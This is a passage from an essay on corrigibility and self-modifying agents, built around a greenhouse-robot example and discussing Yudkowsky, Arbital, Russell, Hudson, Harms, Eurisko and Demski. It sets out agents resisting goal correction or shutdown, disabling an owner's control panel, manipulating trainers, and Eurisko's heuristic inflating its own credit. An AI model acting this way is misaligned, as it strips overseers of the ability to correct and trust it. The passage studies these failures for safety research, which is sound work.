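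Other kinds of error don't build up if the agent always makes the best choice by its own standards, because it never picks a successor it considers worse. If its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 a day, it loses at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 out of 10, however often it modifies itself. The loss from errors in its beliefs or its discount rate also has a fixed limit. But such an agent has no reason to correct the error in its utility function.

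### A damaged goal and a mistaken one

Everitt and colleagues consider only changes that the agent makes to itself, which leaves out changes caused by cosmic rays. While the greenhouse robot's target is still 22 degrees, it has a good reason to guard against these. Suppose that each season has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fault that changes the goal record and destroys a harvest worth $1,000. Restoring the record every night from a protected copy costs ten cents a season and avoids an expected loss of about a dollar, so the robot should set this up.

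After a bit flip changes the target to 54, the robot has a reason to prevent the midnight restoration instead of a reason to keep it. It can foresee that the restoration will lower the target, which is a loss by its new goal, so it will cancel the restoration if it can. The restoration therefore has to run independently of the planner.

The robot could instead keep three copies of the target and act on the majority. One flipped bit then leaves its goal unchanged, and the robot has the same reason to repair the damaged copy as it has to repair a broken sensor.

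Neither method helps if the goal was wrong from the start. Suppose the owner wanted 22 degrees but typed 32. All three copies contain 32, and the nightly restoration writes 32 again. Nothing has broken, and the robot has no record of 22.

Yudkowsky describes what happens when the owner then tries to correct the goal. An AI has goals G1, G2 and G3, and its programmers want to remove G3. Its future self will pursue all three goals if it stops them, but only G1 and G2 if it lets them. The AI judges these outcomes by its present goals, which include G3, so it stops the programmers.

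### Treating a goal as a guess

Yudkowsky's remedy is external reference semantics, in which an AI treats the content of its goals as a set of hypotheses about something outside it. (His causal validity semantics extends a similar attitude to the AI's code.) He distinguishes three ways in which an AI might understand its goal. For the greenhouse robot, they would be:

1. "Reach whatever temperature is in the goal record."
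2. "Reach 32 degrees."
3. "Give the owner the temperature they want, which is probably 32 degrees."

With the first goal, the robot can succeed by writing the current temperature into the record, much like the hedonistic agent. The second goal prevents this but makes the robot resist the owner's correction. With the third goal, a correction is useful evidence about what the robot is trying to achieve, and rewriting the record doesn't help the robot because it doesn't change what the owner wants.

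Yudkowsky works through the probabilities for an AI that is 90% sure it has something right. Applied to the greenhouse, his figures mean that if 32 is right, the owner confirms it 80% of the time, wrongly objects 0.01% of the time, and otherwise says nothing. If 32 is wrong, the owner objects 90% of the time, wrongly confirms it 1% of the time, and otherwise says nothing. One objection then raises the probability that 32 is wrong from 10% to 99.9%. Silence raises the probability that 32 is right from 90% to about 95%, because the owner is more likely to comment if it is wrong.

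The robot also has a reason to stay open to correction before anyone objects. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of reaching 32 degrees, and 32 has a 90% chance of being what the owner wants. Ignoring cases where the plan misses 32 but happens to reach the temperature the owner wants, it has an 81% chance of success. Doubt about the target usually doesn't change which plan the robot chooses, because it affects most plans equally. But it counts against a plan to disconnect the owner's control panel, because the robot would then be less likely to find out that the target was wrong.

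An agent that accepts correction can still do harm before anyone corrects it. In one of Yudkowsky's imaginary dialogues, an AI agrees to revise its goals, then apologises for having already turned the Midwest into copies of its programmer. In the next version, the AI remembers that it has been wrong about its goals before and asks before acting.

He also warns that a number isn't a probability just because it is called one. Suppose the robot simply gives a target more weight each time the owner presses a "yes" button. Its real goal may then be to have the button pressed, in which case it will resist any change that makes a press less likely.

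If the robot aims at what the owner wants, its openness to correction should survive self-modification for as long as it is useful. A successor that ignored the owner would probably do worse by the robot's present goal, so preserving that goal gives the robot a reason to stay open to correction. By contrast, Everitt and colleagues warn about designs in which learning replaces one utility function with another, because an agent built that way has a reason to turn itself into one that doesn't learn.

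### The hard problem of corrigibility

Arbital's *Corrigibility* gives a broader definition of an agent that accepts correction. A corrigible agent doesn't interfere when its programmers try to modify it or shut it down. It doesn't manipulate them, deceive them or hide its reasoning. It also preserves these properties when it modifies itself or builds other agents, or it doesn't want to do either.

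Designers could try to secure each property with a separate rule, but a capable agent may find ways around the rules. For example, if its utility function penalizes manipulation, it has a reason to look for actions that have the same effect without meeting the definition of manipulation.

The hard problem of corrigibility is to find a single attitude that would produce all these properties. An agent with this attitude would reason as if it were incomplete and its makers might have made mistakes in designing it, including in the method they gave it for learning what they want.

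Ordinary uncertainty doesn't have this effect. Arbital points out that an agent unsure of its utility function will normally average over the possibilities and take the action with the highest expected score. If it believes its programmers' wishes determine the right utility function, a sufficiently advanced agent might take the programmers apart to learn everything about them, then carry on without them. A corrigible agent would need to suspect that its formula for learning from them was wrong, in a way that "isn't just one more kind of uncertainty to be summed over".

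This attitude may have a simple core that doesn't depend on the details of human values, which is one reason for hope. Aliens building an AI might want it to have the same attitude. Arbital suggests that an agent could imagine that it is building another AI and might make mistakes, and ask how it would want that AI to behave. If the greenhouse robot were designing an assistant and knew it might mistype the target temperature, it would want the assistant to check with the robot before heating the tomatoes to 54 degrees.

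An agent that really had this attitude should keep it, because it would doubt any argument for removing it and consult its makers first. But no one has defined the attitude precisely enough to prove this. Testing can't prove it either, because an agent that accepts correction while weak might apply the same principle differently once it is more capable. Arbital therefore treats this general attitude as a second line of defence, alongside specific measures such as a reliable suspend button.

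### Fully updated deference

An agent that defers only because it is unsure of its goal may stop deferring once it expects to learn nothing more about that goal. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* explains this objection using the example of an AI that considers three possible utility functions.

In a greenhouse version, the robot thinks the owner is equally likely to want lettuce at 12 degrees, tomatoes at 22 or orchids at 30. It starts heating the air to 30, and the owner reaches for the off switch. The robot concludes that orchids are wrong and that the other two crops are equally likely. Suppose growing the right crop at its ideal temperature scores 100, growing the wrong one scores 0, and a compromise of 17 degrees scores 30 for either crop. If the robot switches off, the owner will grow the right crop by hand, which scores 70.

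| Option | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Grow tomatoes at 22 degrees | 50 |
| Grow lettuce at 12 degrees | 50 |
| Compromise at 17 degrees | 30 |
| Switch off and let the owner take over | 70 |
| Stay on, find out what the owner wants, then grow it | 95 |

Among the first four options, switching off is best, even though the owner is a worse gardener than the robot. This is the appeal of making an agent uncertain about its goal. But the robot does better still with the fifth option, in which it avoids the off switch, sees which seeds the owner buys, and loses only five points through the delay.

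If the owner does want tomatoes or lettuce, this at least produces a good harvest. The danger arises if the right goal isn't one of the robot's hypotheses. Suppose the owner has sold the greenhouse and wants it cold and empty. The robot can't represent that goal, so however much it learns, it will settle on a crop and resist any attempt to stop it. It already has a reason to resist now, because it can foresee that it will reach a conclusion of its own.

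*Corrigibility* also describes an AI that is unsure whether an opiate or a stimulant makes people happiest. If people resist the opiate, the AI switches to the stimulant without considering that they might not want to be drugged.

Making the robot believe that it can't learn the right goal by watching the owner would not be a good fix, because it would also remove the robot's reason to switch off. The robot was willing to switch off only because it believed the owner's actions would reflect the right goal, and if they do, it can learn from them. If nothing could settle which goal is right, the robot would treat the average of its remaining hypotheses as a fixed goal.

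The same problem arises if the owner tries to change the rule by which the robot infers a goal from behaviour. The robot can foresee that the new rule will lead it to a different goal, and its present rule gives it a reason to prevent the change.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange on this between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who leads the Berkeley research group that developed the uncertainty approach. Russell argues that an AI would become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. Otherwise it would act cautiously and ask permission. Staying switched on to observe people is also an action they might object to, so an uncertain AI should let them veto it unless staying on is certain to be harmless. Russell adds that if the goal the AI learnt was only 0.1% wrong, people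 would still get at least 99.9% of what they wanted, probably far more than they could achieve alone.

Yudkowsky replies that an AI stops asking once gathering more evidence isn't worth the effort, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects any learning rule people currently know how to write to end up far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an AI that needed no correction, but an AI built with one line of that rule missing wouldn't let the programmers add it.

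The article suggests that the disagreement depends on whether an AI's model of human goals can be wrong in a way that evidence can't correct. This can happen in an agent made of fallible parts. Suppose the greenhouse robot assigns a probability of one in a billion to 22 degrees being the right temperature. Three independent remarks from the owner, each a thousand times as likely if 22 is right as if it is wrong, raise this to about 50%. But if a fault has set the probability to exactly zero, no number of remarks will raise it. Starting with many hypotheses, as Russell recommends, helps when the agent doesn't yet know the goal, but not when a fault has damaged its list of hypotheses.

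A robot that defers to its owner because it is uncertain is therefore unlikely to defer indefinitely if it can modify itself. Once it expects to learn nothing more from the owner, it loses nothing by deleting the code that makes it listen. If the owner might use that code to stop it, the robot has a reason to delete the code.

Arbital suggests that a solution might resemble Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells someone that they will die in whichever of two cities they choose. A corrigible agent would similarly have to believe that whatever it concluded about its goal would be wrong, even after it took this warning into account, and that the only safe choice was to shut down.

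### Corrigibility as the only goal

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes giving an AI the single overriding objective of empowering particular people to guide, correct and control it. The AI would value its own survival only as a means to this end. The greenhouse robot would grow tomatoes because its owner had asked for them, and would stop as soon as the owner changed their mind.

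This makes goal preservation useful to the designers. If the robot considered deleting its deference, it would foresee that the owner would have less control over it, and it would judge that a loss by its present goal. *0. CAST*, Harms's overview of the proposal, advises against making corrigibility one goal among several. A robot that valued both obedience and tomatoes might disobey to get a large enough harvest.

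The disposition should therefore survive self-modification if the agent has exactly this goal, but that is hard to achieve. Harms tried to define the goal mathematically with a formula meant to measure a person's power, and later found that the formula rewards something close to the opposite.

In the greenhouse example, the formula uses two randomly chosen preferences, what the owner really wants and v, which determines the score. The robot's total is the expected score when the owner asks for v, minus the expected score when the owner asks for what they really want. The subtraction is meant to reward the robot for letting the owner's requests affect the outcome.

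Suppose each preference is equally likely to be for a warm greenhouse or a cool one. The score is 1 if the greenhouse matches v, 0 if it doesn't, and −10 if the robot ruins the greenhouse.

- An obedient robot always scores 1 when the owner asks for v. When the owner asks for what they really want, this matches v half the time, for an average of 0.5. The total is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
- A perverse robot obeys requests that differ from what the owner really wants, and ruins the greenhouse otherwise. When the owner asks for v, it scores −10 half the time and 1 half the time, for an average of −4.5. When the owner asks for what they really want, it always scores −10. The total is −4.5 − (−10) = 5.5.

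The formula therefore ranks the perverse robot higher. Since people usually ask for what they want, this robot would nearly always ruin the greenhouse. Harms observes that such an agent could easily ruin things by modifying itself so that it no longer accepts correction.

Removing the subtracted part avoids this result, but it gives the robot a reason to gather resources that would be useful for most possible preferences when the owner's request is unclear. Harms now recommends discarding the formula.

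Harms has also become less optimistic about correcting an AI that is nearly corrigible. The original hope was that such an AI would help its designers fix its remaining faults until it was fully corrigible. But a small improvement in corrigibility might require a large change to the AI's design, and a large change could leave the AI no longer corrigible enough to help with further repairs.

Faults may also remain after designers stop seeing warning signs. If an engine stops rattling after a repair, an engineer can drive the car to see whether the repair fixed the cause or only the noise. With a powerful AI, a similar test could do irreversible harm. Harms still considers corrigibility a better target than the whole of human values, but thinks designers need a much better theory of how minds work to achieve it. When Wilbin interviewed Harms in October 2025, there had been essentially no experiments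 on the proposal.

### A goal that accepts updates

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, takes a different approach. It starts with an ordinary goal and changes how the agent earns its reward:

1. With every action, the agent can also choose to accept or refuse updates to its goal. Refusing costs nothing.
2. For each action, the agent predicts how well it would achieve its original goal if it refused updates.
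3. It immediately receives this predicted amount as its reward, whether it accepts or refuses, plus a small bonus for accepting. It cares only about this immediate reward.

Suppose tending the plants is worth 10 to the greenhouse robot if the owner never changes its goal. If the robot accepts updates, the owner will probably change the goal, which lowers the value to 4. The robot could also prevent this by disabling the owner's control panel, at a cost of 2. With a bonus of 0.1, its choices are:

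| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Tend the plants and refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Disable the panel and refuse updates | 8 | 8 |
| Disable the panel and accept updates | 8 | 8.1 |
| Tend the plants and accept updates | 4 | 10.1 |

The robot refuses updates under the original goal, but under the transformed goal it accepts them and leaves the panel alone. Because it can refuse an update without losing anything, it never has a reason to sacrifice anything to block updates another way, and the bonus then makes it accept. The robot still plans ahead, because its predictions include the later results of its actions.

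Hudson proves that the transformed goal gives the agent no reason to avoid updates and doesn't reduce its performance before an update arrives. The proof assumes that the original goal doesn't include blocking updates as an end in itself. The performance result also assumes that the environment doesn't react to which goal the agent has.

The timing of the reward solves a problem with an earlier proposal, utility indifference, which gives an agent the same utility for shutting down as it expected from continuing. Before someone shut it down, such an agent could gain by persuading itself that its future would be wonderful. In Hudson's method, the reward can arrive after the agent chooses an action but before it acts, so it is then too late for the agent to raise the reward by changing its beliefs or its goal.

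Hudson tested the method in two small simulated worlds. In the first, an agent had to cross tiles that could shut it down. Some of these shutdowns were legitimate commands and some were not, and the agent could press buttons to disable them. Agents with the transformed goal usually disabled only the illegitimate ones, which agents with other reward schemes almost never did. In the second world, picking unripe fruit under supervision led to an update that taught the agent to pick only ripe fruit. The transformed goal came closest to producing the intended behaviour. A large reward for accepting updates also did well, but agents with that reward often ignored ripe fruit beside them to get updated.

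Whether the disposition would survive self-modification depends on the version. The basic transformation gives the robot no reason to remove it and little reason to keep it. Hudson notes that the method doesn't discourage actions that block updates without any loss to the robot, and deleting the bonus might be such an action.

A second version is meant to pass the disposition on to successors. The agent can refuse updates to any agents it creates and to any that they create in turn, so it has no reason to make them resist updates. It also receives a large penalty for creating an agent that doesn't pass the disposition on. This works only if the designers can identify every action that would create such an agent. A robot that changed its planner one line at a time might never take an action that counted as creating a successor.

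Even if the disposition lasts, someone has to notice the mistake and send an update before the plants die. The method also depends on the bonus itself being undamaged. If a flipped bit made the bonus negative, the robot would use its free option to refuse every update, including the one that would correct the bonus.

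## Must some part of the agent be beyond revision?

A designer could protect the bonus in Hudson's method by storing it where the robot can't change it. But if the designer got the bonus wrong, the robot couldn't correct it. Similarly, philosophers have long argued over whether people can revise all their beliefs, including the principles that guide revision.

### Neurath's ship

Otto Neurath, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, compared people who revise their beliefs to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea. They can never take it into dry dock and start again with the best materials. They can replace any plank while standing on the others, but not all of them at once.

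*Is Everything Revisable?* expresses the difference in logical notation. Let Rev(p) mean that someone revises the belief p, and let ◊ mean "it is possible that":

- ∀p ◊Rev(p) means that for each belief, someone could revise it at some point.
- ◊∀p Rev(p) means that someone could revise every belief at the same time.

Some part of the machine has to stay fixed at each moment, but it doesn't have to be the same part each time. If the greenhouse robot replaces a different one of its seven parts each night, it will have replaced all seven within a week, although six stayed in place every night.

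One objection to Neurath's picture is that a ship sinks if the sailors remove a plank below the waterline. Some of the robot's parts are like that plank. On a freezing night the robot can't go an hour without a planner, so the new planner must be running before it removes the old one. The same applies to its editor.

### Quine, Katz and Colyvan

W. V. Quine, who adopted Neurath's picture, claimed in 1951 that "no statement is immune to revision". When a prediction fails, at least one of the beliefs behind it must be wrong, but the failure doesn't show which. Quine advised choosing the change that keeps the whole system simple and disturbs it least. He thought such changes could extend even to logic, since some physicists and philosophers had proposed simplifying quantum mechanics by giving up the law that every statement is either true or false.

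Jerrold Katz objected in 1998 that Quine's view that every belief is revisable undermines itself. He took it to rest on three principles: avoid contradictions, treat every belief as revisable, and prefer simpler systems. Katz argued that every argument for revising a belief uses these principles as premises. An argument that one of them is false would therefore contradict one of its own premises, so its premises couldn't all be true. In his words, such a revision "saws off the limb on which the argument rests". If the reasoner drops the principle without calling it false, the argument loses a premise it needed. Nobody could then rationally revise the principles, although they would be revisable according to Quine.

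Elstein (2007), in *A New Revisability Paradox*, points out that a reasoner can use a premise in an argument to reject it without depending on it. The reasoner can suppose that a principle is true, derive its negation, and conclude that the principle is false. A reasoner can reject the principle that every belief is revisable in this way, but not the ban on contradictions, because the method relies on that ban.

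Mark Colyvan gave a more general reply in 2006. He argued that what matters is which principles the reasoner can defend at each time. The reasoner can defend the old principle before the revision and the new one afterwards, because the new principle is then among the reasoner's beliefs and follows trivially from itself. Colyvan compared giving up universal revisability to voting democratically for a dictatorship, which is unwise but not paradoxical.

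A defence this easy would protect any belief, including one introduced by a fault. Elstein gives a better reason for the change. The old principles were unstable because they led to a contradiction that they also prohibited. The new ones don't have this problem, and they don't forbid the revision that produced them.

Elstein then describes a belief that fails this last test, namely that some beliefs are revisable. Someone who gave it up would have to hold that no experience could justify a change of belief, including the change they had just made, so they would have to regard their new view as a mistake.

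*Is Everything Revisable?* goes further and argues that the thesis that every belief is revisable is false on both readings. It uses a strong system of modal logic to argue that if the thesis is true, it is necessarily true. It then claims that nobody could have a good reason to give up a necessary truth of this kind, so belief in the thesis would itself be unrevisable, which makes the thesis false. The claim about good reasons is doubtful for an agent made of fallible parts. The paper itself counts the discovery that one's sources of evidence are unreliable as a good reason to drop a belief. A robot that finds a fault in its logic circuits has such a reason to suspend even a necessarily true conclusion.

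### From beliefs to machine parts

In *Katz's Revisability Paradox Dissolved*, Tamminga and Verhaegh (2013) reject Katz's assumption that the principles of revision are among the beliefs under revision. They regard the principles as properties of the mechanism that revises the beliefs.

In a formal model by Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, a reasoner ranks its beliefs by how reluctant it is to give them up. When it gives up a belief A, it keeps another belief B only if it would give up A more readily than "A or B". Suppose a robot believes A, "the sensor is sound", and B, "the air is at 60 degrees". If it believes B only because the sensor reads 60, its only reason for believing "A or B" is A, so when it gives up A it gives up B as well. If a thermometer on the vent motor also reads high, "A or B" has support that doesn't depend on A, and the robot keeps B.

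This reasoner can give up any belief except a law of logic, because its mechanism automatically adds every law of logic to its beliefs. To remove a law, someone has to replace the mechanism with one that uses a weaker logic. Tamminga and Verhaegh also note that adding the sentence "There are no contradictions here" to a set of beliefs doesn't keep contradictions out, but a suitable mechanism can do so without that sentence.

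The same is true of a machine. The greenhouse robot's memory might contain the sentence "I can revise any of my parts" while its hardware prevents the editor from writing to the checker. The robot's wiring and permissions determine what it can revise. Katz's argument also doesn't rule out replacing the checker, since the old checker can approve a new one and then be switched off while the new one keeps working. Whether the new checker is better remains an open question, and its approval of itself is no more informative than Colyvan's trivial argument.

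Elstein's paradox has a practical counterpart, because an agent that can revise everything can lose that ability in a single step. The robot could permanently block its editor from making changes, perhaps because of a fault in its reasoning. A person who concluded that no belief is revisable could still be talked out of it, but no argument would unblock the robot's editor.

Some basic skills may also have to be in place before any revision starts. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that someone who can't apply general rules to particular cases couldn't learn to do so by accepting a general rule, because they would have to apply that rule too. Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) accept that people can't acquire certain basic skills this way, but argue that people who already have them can rationally revise their logic. Hofweber (2021) argues that revising one's logic is never rational. In a machine,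 an engineer or a second editor can install a missing skill directly, but whatever does the installing must already work well enough to do it.

### A protected core

One way to keep part of an agent working is to give the agent a protected core that it can't change. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that ended up with one. Eurisko searched for new concepts and heuristics (rules of thumb) in areas such as the design of naval fleets and computer chips. It stored each heuristic as a record with separate entries for its conditions, actions and estimated worth, so heuristics could modify other heuristics.

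This sometimes worked well. Eurisko once tried to generalise a successful heuristic by changing "and" to "or" in the test for when the heuristic might be relevant. The new version passed this test much more often but wasn't useful any more often, so Eurisko deleted it. It then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, such as never changing "and" to "or" in a heuristic's conditions. Because most of these rules were probably too extreme, Eurisko followed each one only some of the time and recorded the results. It permanently kept the rule about "and" and "or", along with a variant of one other.

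Eurisko was much worse at changing ordinary program code. It learnt that one test for equality was faster than another but stricter, and substituted the faster test in parts of its own code. Most of these changes caused bugs, though a few were improvements. Lenat had also represented the main control loop in a form that Eurisko could read and edit. Letting it edit the loop "always resulted in bugs". Reading it was more useful, because it helped Eurisko explain what it was doing and detect when it might be stuck in an endless loop.

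The protected core was a response to a heuristic called H59, which soon reached a worth of nearly 999, almost the highest possible. Lenat eventually found that H59 had raised its worth by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture. Heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could have changed an ordinary safeguard, so Lenat added a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program couldn't modify.

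Another heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. It was itself machine-made, and by luck it was among the first that Eurisko deleted. If Eurisko had been deleting it and 100 other machine-made heuristics in random order, it would on average have lost 50 of the others before reaching this one. A core that protected only the credit system would not have prevented those losses.

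A protected core works best when its job is simple enough for its designers to get right, such as recording which heuristic made a discovery or checking the steps of a proof. Its main weakness is that the agent can't repair a mistake in it. If the greenhouse robot's daytime-only checker were in the core, the robot couldn't replace it. Current self-modifying agents with fixed evaluators have the same limitation. The protection blocks only the agent's own edits, so a cosmic ray can still damage the core.

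Demski's *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* makes a related criticism of systems in which one level oversees the rest. Nothing oversees the top level, which may be just as faulty as the levels below it.

### No core at all

Yudkowsky proposes that an agent should judge each of its principles using all of them together, so that none is exempt from revision. The greenhouse robot might use its world-model to check its planner, and its records of past mistakes to check its world-model. It could also examine the principle that past mistakes are a guide to future ones.

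Yudkowsky accepts that this reasoning is circular, because the robot has to rely on its principles while deciding whether to trust them. But he argues that an agent can only examine its mind with the mind it has, and that exempting a principle from examination wouldn't make it more reliable. The examination is still a real test, because a principle can fail it.

However, an agent's principles can agree with one another and still be unsound. Yudkowsky considers a mind that expects past patterns to stop holding. This way of thinking has always failed, but by the mind's own standards that is a reason to expect it to succeed next time.

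This design works best when one part is faulty and the others are sound enough to reveal the fault. A majority vote among three copies of the robot's target temperature repairs one damaged copy. But if two copies have changed from 22 to 54, the vote overwrites the only correct one, and all three then agree on the wrong value.

A more hopeful reader's comment on *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* suggests that there may be only a few self-consistent ways of thinking for an agent to end up with. If the end result depended continuously on the starting point, small errors at the start would make no difference. But if different starting points lead to different results, continuity must fail at some boundary between them, where a tiny change decides the outcome, as one extra damaged copy does for the target temperature.

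There is also no settled way to calculate how much trust each part should get. Demski points out that if hypotheses can judge hypotheses, an agent's trust in one of them may depend on how much it already trusts that same hypothesis. For example, suppose the robot has two methods of judging planners, H and K, which can also rate each other. H rates itself at 90%, while K rates H at 20%. If the robot gives H a weight of w and K the rest, and sets w equal to the average rating that H receives, then

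w = 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w),

so w is 2/3. If H rates itself at 100% instead, the only solution is w = 1. H takes all the weight although K's rating of it is still 20%, much as H59 rose to the top of Eurisko's list by giving itself credit. New evidence makes the calculation harder still, because a change in the weight of one hypothesis alters the ratings of all the others.

### An outside corrector

An agent could instead rely on a person who can change any part of it, including the part that handles corrections. Demski's series *Pointing at Normativity* proposes a simple, weak form of corrigibility of this kind, called complete feedback.

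Demski contrasts it with training by reward. A robot rewarded for good harvests might conclude that it should grow good tomatoes, or that it should do whatever makes the owner give a reward. Both hypotheses predict the same rewards, so no reward can rule out the second.

With complete feedback, the owner can act on the hypothesis directly. Demski's example is the market in logical induction, where the trainer can add any trading program. If an existing trader keeps buying shares in "it is safe to deceive the owner", the trainer can add a program that computes each of that trader's trades and makes the opposite trade, which cancels the trader's influence. The trainer might also be able to change the traders' weights directly.

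The agent should have no reason to avoid such corrections, although Demski says this part of the argument needs to be more precise. If the agent expects the trainer to tell it soon that standing still is best, it will stand still immediately. A trainer who doesn't want this can plan to give a different instruction, such as "stand still from now until I tell you otherwise".

Complete feedback works best when the trainer can see what is wrong, since no part of the agent is then out of reach. Its main weakness is that people can't inspect every hypothesis in a large system. Ruling out hypotheses one at a time can also make similar ones more likely. Suppose three almost identical bad planners each have a probability of 20%, and a good one has 40%. Ruling out one of the bad planners raises the other two to 25% each, because the remaining probabilities have to be scaled up to add to 100%. The agent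 therefore needs to learn from each correction what kind of hypothesis to avoid.

Another objection is that the agent's learning process may undo the correction. If a system is constantly trained to improve its predictions, and a trainer makes a change that worsens them, further training will counteract the change. If each night's training removes 20% of the remaining change, only about 11% is left after ten nights. Training might also leave the change in place but compensate for it elsewhere in the system. Restoring the goal record from a backup every night would also erase the owner's correction, unless the owner corrected the backup too.

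This objection doesn't apply to every correction. If the robot predicts that it will open the vent at noon and then does so, its prediction is accurate. It would be just as accurate if it predicted that it would leave the vent shut and then did. Training for accuracy doesn't favour either outcome, so it won't counteract a trainer's choice between them.

The agent also has to distinguish legitimate feedback from feedback it got by manipulating the trainer. In Demski's proposal, the agent accepts all the feedback it has already received but doesn't have to trust feedback it expects in the future. The trainer should teach it not to trust approval gained by manipulation, so that it has no reason to seek such approval. No one has worked out how to teach this reliably. The owner's real instructions, instructions from a thief who has the owner's password, and approval the robot won by hiding dead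 plants may all arrive through the same control panel. If the robot learns the wrong distinction, it may lock the panel to keep out feedback it considers illegitimate, including the correction that would fix the mistake. A hypothesis that is already influential could also manipulate the trainer into strengthening it. Demski therefore presents complete feedback as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

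### No perfect feedback at any level

Demski's earlier agenda, *Learning Normativity* (2020), applies the same doubt to the person giving the corrections. Its main example is how children learn a language. Adults make mistakes when they speak, and nobody can state all the rules of grammar, yet children learn to tell correct from incorrect usage, and some end up speaking better than their teachers. No single source defines what is correct, though several provide evidence about it.

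An agent of this kind must be able to reinterpret old feedback. Suppose the owner has often told the greenhouse robot to keep the air at 70 degrees, and the robot has read this as Celsius. If it is unsure of the exact number, it might consider 68 or 72. But if it learns that the owner was using Fahrenheit, it has to reinterpret every instruction and lower its target to about 21 degrees Celsius. A robot with a fixed rule for reading instructions couldn't make this correction, however uncertain it was about each number.

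The robot might also have a faulty way of learning how to interpret instructions, or a faulty way of improving that learning. Demski wants an agent to learn at all these levels. The levels never end and people can give only limited feedback, so a lesson from one level has to carry over to others. Critics doubt that people can give good feedback at the higher levels, where they often miss things that would be obvious in a concrete case. They also suggest that a reasonably good way of interpreting feedback may be enough.

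Demski's first attempt at such an agent uses quantilizers. A quantilizer takes plans from a mostly safe source, ranks them by estimated value, and picks one at random from the top few per cent. If one plan in 10,000 from the source would be catastrophic, picking from the top 10% raises the risk to at most one in 1,000, even if every catastrophic plan ranks near the top. Demski's agent uses quantilizers to choose the source, the estimate of value and the percentage for further quantilizers. It repeats this until another round would make no difference.

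Demski identifies two serious problems with a design meant to leave nothing beyond correction. First, someone has to translate each piece of feedback into a change to the agent, and the agent can't reinterpret that translation later. Second, harmful programs at the start could choose harmless-looking successors with subtle flaws and then disappear, so feedback on the final agent wouldn't reach them. This resembles the hidden flaw in Thompson's altered compiler.

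### The cost of keeping a part fixed

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, argues that the parts of a self-modifying system that it cannot change set an upper limit on its performance. Making one of these parts changeable can raise the limit but never lower it, since the system could always leave the part as it was. Some things stay fixed in any case, such as the hardware's basic operations and the laws of physics.

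The argument is correct about the best result the agent could reach. But by the same reasoning, the worst possible result can only stay the same or get worse, because the agent can now reach every design it could reach before and some new ones. Schaul acknowledges that the way an agent learns may prevent it from returning to the original setting. Making Eurisko's control loop editable raised the theoretical limit but in practice produced only bugs.

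Suppose the greenhouse robot harvests 80 kilograms of tomatoes a season with a fixed checker. If the robot can change its checker, it will either improve the checker and harvest 90 kilograms, or ruin it and harvest nothing. Allowing the change raises the average harvest only if the chance of ruin is below about 11%. If the owner could catch half of the ruined checkers in time and restore the old harvest of 80 kilograms, allowing the change would raise the average harvest as long as the chance of ruin was below 20%. The owner's help matters more if a ruined checker would otherwise remain for many seasons.

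The balance also depends on which part is fixed. Schaul considers closed systems, which receive nothing from outside while they learn, and notes that feedback can correct an agent's behaviour but not the feedback itself. With a fixed way of measuring the harvest, the robot can use the results to improve its planner. If it can also change how it measures the harvest, it needs some other standard to tell whether a new method is more accurate or only makes the harvest look larger.

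A robot could therefore have a checker that it can't change alone but that its owner can replace. For the robot, the checker would be part of a protected core, but it would still be open to revision. The robot could report that the checker had never been given a record from the night, and propose a new checker for the owner to test. This avoids a permanent limit on what the robot can become, but the robot then depends on an owner who is available, can understand the proposal, and hasn't been misled by the robot's report.
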